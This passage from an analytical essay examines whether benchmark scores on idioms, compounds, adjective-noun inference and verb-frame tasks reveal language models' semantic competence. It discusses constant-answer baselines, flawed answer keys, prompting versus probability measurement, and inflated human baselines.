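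Other failures remain after these checks. Nine image networks learned to judge whether two shapes touch, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. People find the second task easy, and they had the same two answers to choose from as the networks, so Firestone considers this a deep difference between people and the networks.

### From a low score to a missing ability

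The argument that a low score reveals a lack of competence has three premises:

1. The task requires combining the meanings of the words in a phrase.
2. People can do the task.
3. The method of getting answers from the model would show the ability if the model had it.

A low score shows that a model lacks an ability if the task requires only that ability, people can do the task, and the method would detect the ability if the model had it. Each condition has failed in at least one of the tests described so far. Choosing a relation label requires knowing the labels as well as the compound, and GPT-4o-mini was the best of seven models at drawing inferences from Chinese compounds but no better than chance at labelling them. People can't always do the task either, since linguistics students named the right relation for only 47% of collocations. The method can also hide an ability. BERT's correlation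 with compositionality ratings ranged from −0.65 to 0.71 depending on how researchers read its vectors, and the probes that scored at chance on compound relations in 2019 had only 1,274 training items.

The argument is stronger for GPT-5.2, which often chose the idiomatic meaning even when a phrase was literal. Native speakers did well on the same kind of question. GPT-5.2 also did well when the phrases were idiomatic, so it could handle the format. But the size of the problem may depend on how the question is asked. GPT-4o, an older model, had no strong preference for either sense when a different test asked it to label the phrase as idiomatic or literal.

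### From a high score to a real ability

A high score indicates linguistic competence only if combining meanings is the only way to score well, the model has not seen the answers before, and the scoring rewards the right meaning. Earlier results count against each of these conditions. A fixed list of the five most common labels beat all seven models on one measure of Chinese compound relations. GPT-3's correct paraphrases of familiar compounds shared more wording with web text than its incorrect ones did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored far higher than linguistics students on compound paraphrases under METEOR, largely because its answers had the same form as the references.

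Tests that block these shortcuts give stronger evidence. One tested GPT-3 on rare and novel compounds. Giving the same answer every time could not have worked, few web pages explain the phrases, and people judged the answers. GPT-3's success is good evidence that it could interpret many new compounds, but its trouble with compounds made of nonsense words leaves it unclear how general that ability was.

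The pattern of errors can also help to separate slips from missing knowledge. Occasional misreadings of familiar idioms produce scattered errors, while not knowing an idiom leads to repeated errors on it. Llama 3.1's errors on the DICE test were closer to the scattered pattern, which fits occasional slips but would also fit a model that is only moderately good at every idiom.

### Adjectives and inference, from outside and inside

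In the argument from a low score, the premise about the method is the hardest to check with a single test. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, therefore tested the same models in two ways, by asking them questions and by examining their vectors. They used three tasks:

- In AddOne, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single adjective. If a runner set a new record, it follows that the runner set a record. If the police arrested an alleged thief, it doesn't follow that they arrested a thief.
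- In PLANE, the model decides whether an adjective still applies when a more general noun replaces the original one. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- CompComb has 45 sets of three words, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat" (a traitor). The model judges which of the two longer words is closer in meaning to "coat".

The tests covered three versions of each of four models: a base version, the same model after training to follow instructions, and a larger version. The models have 2 to 14 billion parameters, and CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder specialise in code, so the results don't represent the strongest models of 2026.

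For AddOne and PLANE, Dhar and colleagues averaged two ways of getting an answer. In one the model wrote its choice, and in the other they compared the probabilities it assigned to the two possible answers. The score is a weighted F1, which means the F1 for each answer, averaged in proportion to how common that answer is in the key. CompComb scores are accuracies averaged over three prompts. The last two rows of the table are not from the study:

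| Model | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| Llama 2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, instruction-tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, instruction-tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
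| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |
| Always the more common answer | 78.49 | 33.33 | – |
| Random guessing | about 57 | 50 | 50 |

Neither size nor instruction tuning helped consistently, and on AddOne both often lowered the score. The vectors gave steadier results. Dhar and colleagues took them from every fifth layer and trained a simple classifier on them for AddOne and PLANE. For CompComb, they checked whether "coat" had a higher cosine similarity with "trenchcoat" than with "turncoat". Scores were consistently above chance across models and layers, and for AddOne and PLANE they usually peaked in the middle layers. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably encode compositional information but don't reliably use it to answer correctly.

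### Two scores that keep recurring

Three models scored exactly 78.49 on AddOne, and five scored exactly 33.33 on PLANE. A program that always gives the same answer would get these scores. Suppose that a share p of the items have the answer "doesn't follow" and a program gives that answer every time. Its precision for this answer is p and its recall is 1, so the F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Its F1 for the other answer is 0. Weighting the two by how common the answers are gives

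weighted F1 = p × 2p/(1 + p) = 2p²/(1 + p)

*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that the most common answer accounts for 85.27% of the AddOne test set. With p = 0.8527, the formula gives 0.7849. With p = 0.5, it gives 0.3333, so the PLANE scores are consistent with giving the same answer to every item if both answers are equally common in the PLANE test set. Eight of the 24 scores on these two tasks therefore probably come from models that gave the same answer every time.

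No model did better on AddOne than it would have by always giving the more common answer, and all scored below random guessing on PLANE. Some models' AddOne scores dropped sharply. Gemma 2 2B fell from 78.49 to 29.61 after instruction tuning, but the base model had probably never distinguished between the sentences. Always giving the rarer answer on AddOne would score only 3.8, so a very low score suggests that a model mostly switched to that answer.

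Such models may have been right. In *Most babies are little and most problems are huge*, Pavlick and Callison-Burch built AddOne by inserting an adjective into a sentence, so the question is whether "the runner set a new record" follows from "the runner set a record". Usually it doesn't, because the adjective adds information. Dhar and colleagues describe the reverse inference, which removes the adjective and usually holds. It's unclear from their description which order their prompts used, but if the prompts also reversed the sentences, a model that correctly answered "follows" would have been marked wrong.

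The PLANE answer key has its own problem. Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, assigned its labels by rule. For adjectives like "small", the rule is that the adjective never carries over to the more general noun. This gives the right label for "a small elephant is a small animal", which is false, but it also makes "a small mouse is a small animal" false. Bertolini and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge the mouse case differently, but they label it negative because the conclusion depends on extra knowledge about mice.

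The above-chance results from probing the models' internal representations are also weaker evidence than they seem. Dhar and colleagues compare the probes with a "random baseline" but don't give its value in the text. If that baseline is random guessing, a probe could beat it on AddOne by always giving the more common answer.

A probe could also learn which answer usually goes with each adjective. Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that this strategy gets 92% of the AddOne test pairs right, one point below human agreement. It works because the training and test pairs share adjectives, though never the same adjective and noun together. The probes may therefore have learned facts about single words. The probes also trained on thousands of labelled pairs (4,481 for AddOne and 60,012 for PLANE), while the prompted models had no such training. Dhar and colleagues caution that finding information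 in a layer doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

Prompted answers can also differ from what a model's word probabilities suggest. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two on the same items. To test whether a model knows what archers do, they checked whether it gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the". Then they asked the model which word was more likely to come next. They used 395 such sentence pairs, and also tested models on predicting the last word of a sentence and judging grammar, for example whether "Every child has studied" is better than "Every child have studied".

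Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as asking it a question, and the two methods agreed less the further the question was from predicting the next word. Models also did better when they compared two sentences than when they judged one at a time. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted question is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

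Hu and Levy suggest that if the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models, competence could be the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, and performance could be its answers to prompts. Roni Katzir disagrees. People can recover from a mistake if they have more time, but he argues that for a language model "further time and resources are of no use", so its errors reflect its competence directly. Hu and Levy point out that solved examples or room to reason can correct a model's answers. Results from newer models support this point. On the FrameBench test described below, the small model Qwen3.5-2B scored 48.5% when it answered immediately and 80.3% when it could reason first.

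Probabilities are not always the better measure, though. In Rambelli and colleagues' test of compound relations, Mistral did better when it chose a description from a list than when they picked the description with the highest probability. Probability also reflects how natural a sentence sounds. Dhar and colleagues' second method compares the probabilities of two answers to a question, so it is not a direct measurement in Hu and Levy's sense. Direct measurement is also often impossible for commercial models. Two days before Hu and Levy's article was accepted, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary words for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

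The method can affect people and models in opposite ways. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, described small groups of friends, enemies, parents and children and asked about phrases like "the friend of the parent of Amber". One task was to name the person, and the other was to write the phrase as a formula, friend(parent(amber)). These are the average accuracies in percent:

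| | Naming the person | Writing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82.8 | 71.1 |
| Five language models | 79.8 | 95.0 |

Testing only formulas would suggest that the models are better than people at combining meanings, while testing only names would show little difference. The averages understate the models' ability, because the models' questions had up to five relations and people's had only two. But the opposite strengths also appear when only questions with two relations are compared.

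### When models pass the human score

Human scores are performance too. In Yano and Sasano (2026), in *FrameBench*, models have to work out what situation a verb describes. A man who left the bank after talking with a friend walked out of a building, while a man who left the bank at the age of sixty probably quit his job there. The second sentence doesn't mention a job, so the reader has to supply it, much as a reader of "baby oil" has to supply what the oil is for. Each question comes with two sentences and four possible answers: one sentence, the other, both or neither. These are some of the accuracies in percent:

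| | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| People (three per language) | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 97.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 96.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 98.6 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, with reasoning | 80.3 | 60.7 |

Yano and Sasano took their human scores from the same annotators who checked the items. They kept an item only if at least two of the three annotators answered it correctly and at least two found it acceptable, which removed many of the annotators' errors. They warn that the human scores may therefore be too high.

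Filtering raised annotators' average accuracy from 89.4% on all 731 English items to 93.8% on the 599 that remained, and from 86.2% to 91.4% in Japanese. These averages use, for each item, whichever of its two sentence pairs fewer annotators got right.

This bias favours people, so it can't explain why several models outscored them. The filter may have helped the models too, by removing faulty items and some of the hardest ones. GPT-5 wrote the items, which might have given it an advantage, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which didn't, scored slightly higher in both languages.

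The result is good evidence that the best models match people on this task, but weak evidence that they understand verbs better than people do. Any adult native speaker knows the difference between leaving a building and leaving a job, so the 3.7 points people lose in English are probably due to inattention or faulty items. Scores this close to 100% can't be used to rank the best models and people by competence.

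It is a mistake to assume that people would score 100%. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the bias of scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Fine-tuned BERT found only about half of the light verb constructions in SemanticQA, but linguistics students did little better.

A benchmark that requires technical labels can also understate a model's knowledge. Yano and Sasano gave the models a second task, naming the type of situation a verb describes. GPT-5 scored 84.0% on this in English, 15 points lower than on the plain questions. The naming task has no human score, so it's unclear how much of that gap people would also show.

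### Weak semantics or weak instruments

In their 2024 survey, Miletić and Schulte im Walde conclude that transformers, the type of model that includes BERT and GPT, capture the meaning of multiword expressions inconsistently and rely on surface patterns and memorised information. They therefore question whether such models can robustly represent fine distinctions in meaning. In one study they review, a translation model processed the words of an idiom more like a unit when the idiom was figurative. But when researchers removed some of the encoded information, the model went back to translating the idiom word for word.

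Miletić and Schulte im Walde also caution that many of the results are not directly comparable, and that conclusions about one type of phrase or model can't be extended to others. For example, different studies have found that rare compounds are harder for models than common ones, easier, or no different. Most of the research is on English, and much of it uses BERT and related models.

Some of the gaps narrowed with training. A version of BERT trained to guess hidden Chinese idioms chose the right idiom 86.3% of the time, within a point of human accuracy. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa interpreted new metaphors with 90.3% accuracy, within five points of people. Training can teach a model the task's conventions as well as the meanings, so these results don't settle whether the models had the ability beforehand.

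One way to tell whether a low score reflects a model's poor grasp of meaning or a flawed test is to change the test and keep the model the same. Clearer descriptions of the same compound relations raised Mistral's accuracy, so at least part of its earlier shortfall came from the test. In contrast, models did badly on reversed phrases such as "law school" and "school law" whichever layer or vector the testers used. This is strong evidence of a real weakness in those models, but they date from 2018 to 2020.

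Few tests of newer models use several methods on the same phrases and also test people on them. Even SemanticQA uses different sentences for each of its idiom tasks, so its results don't show whether a model that fails to explain an idiom can still choose the right meaning for it.
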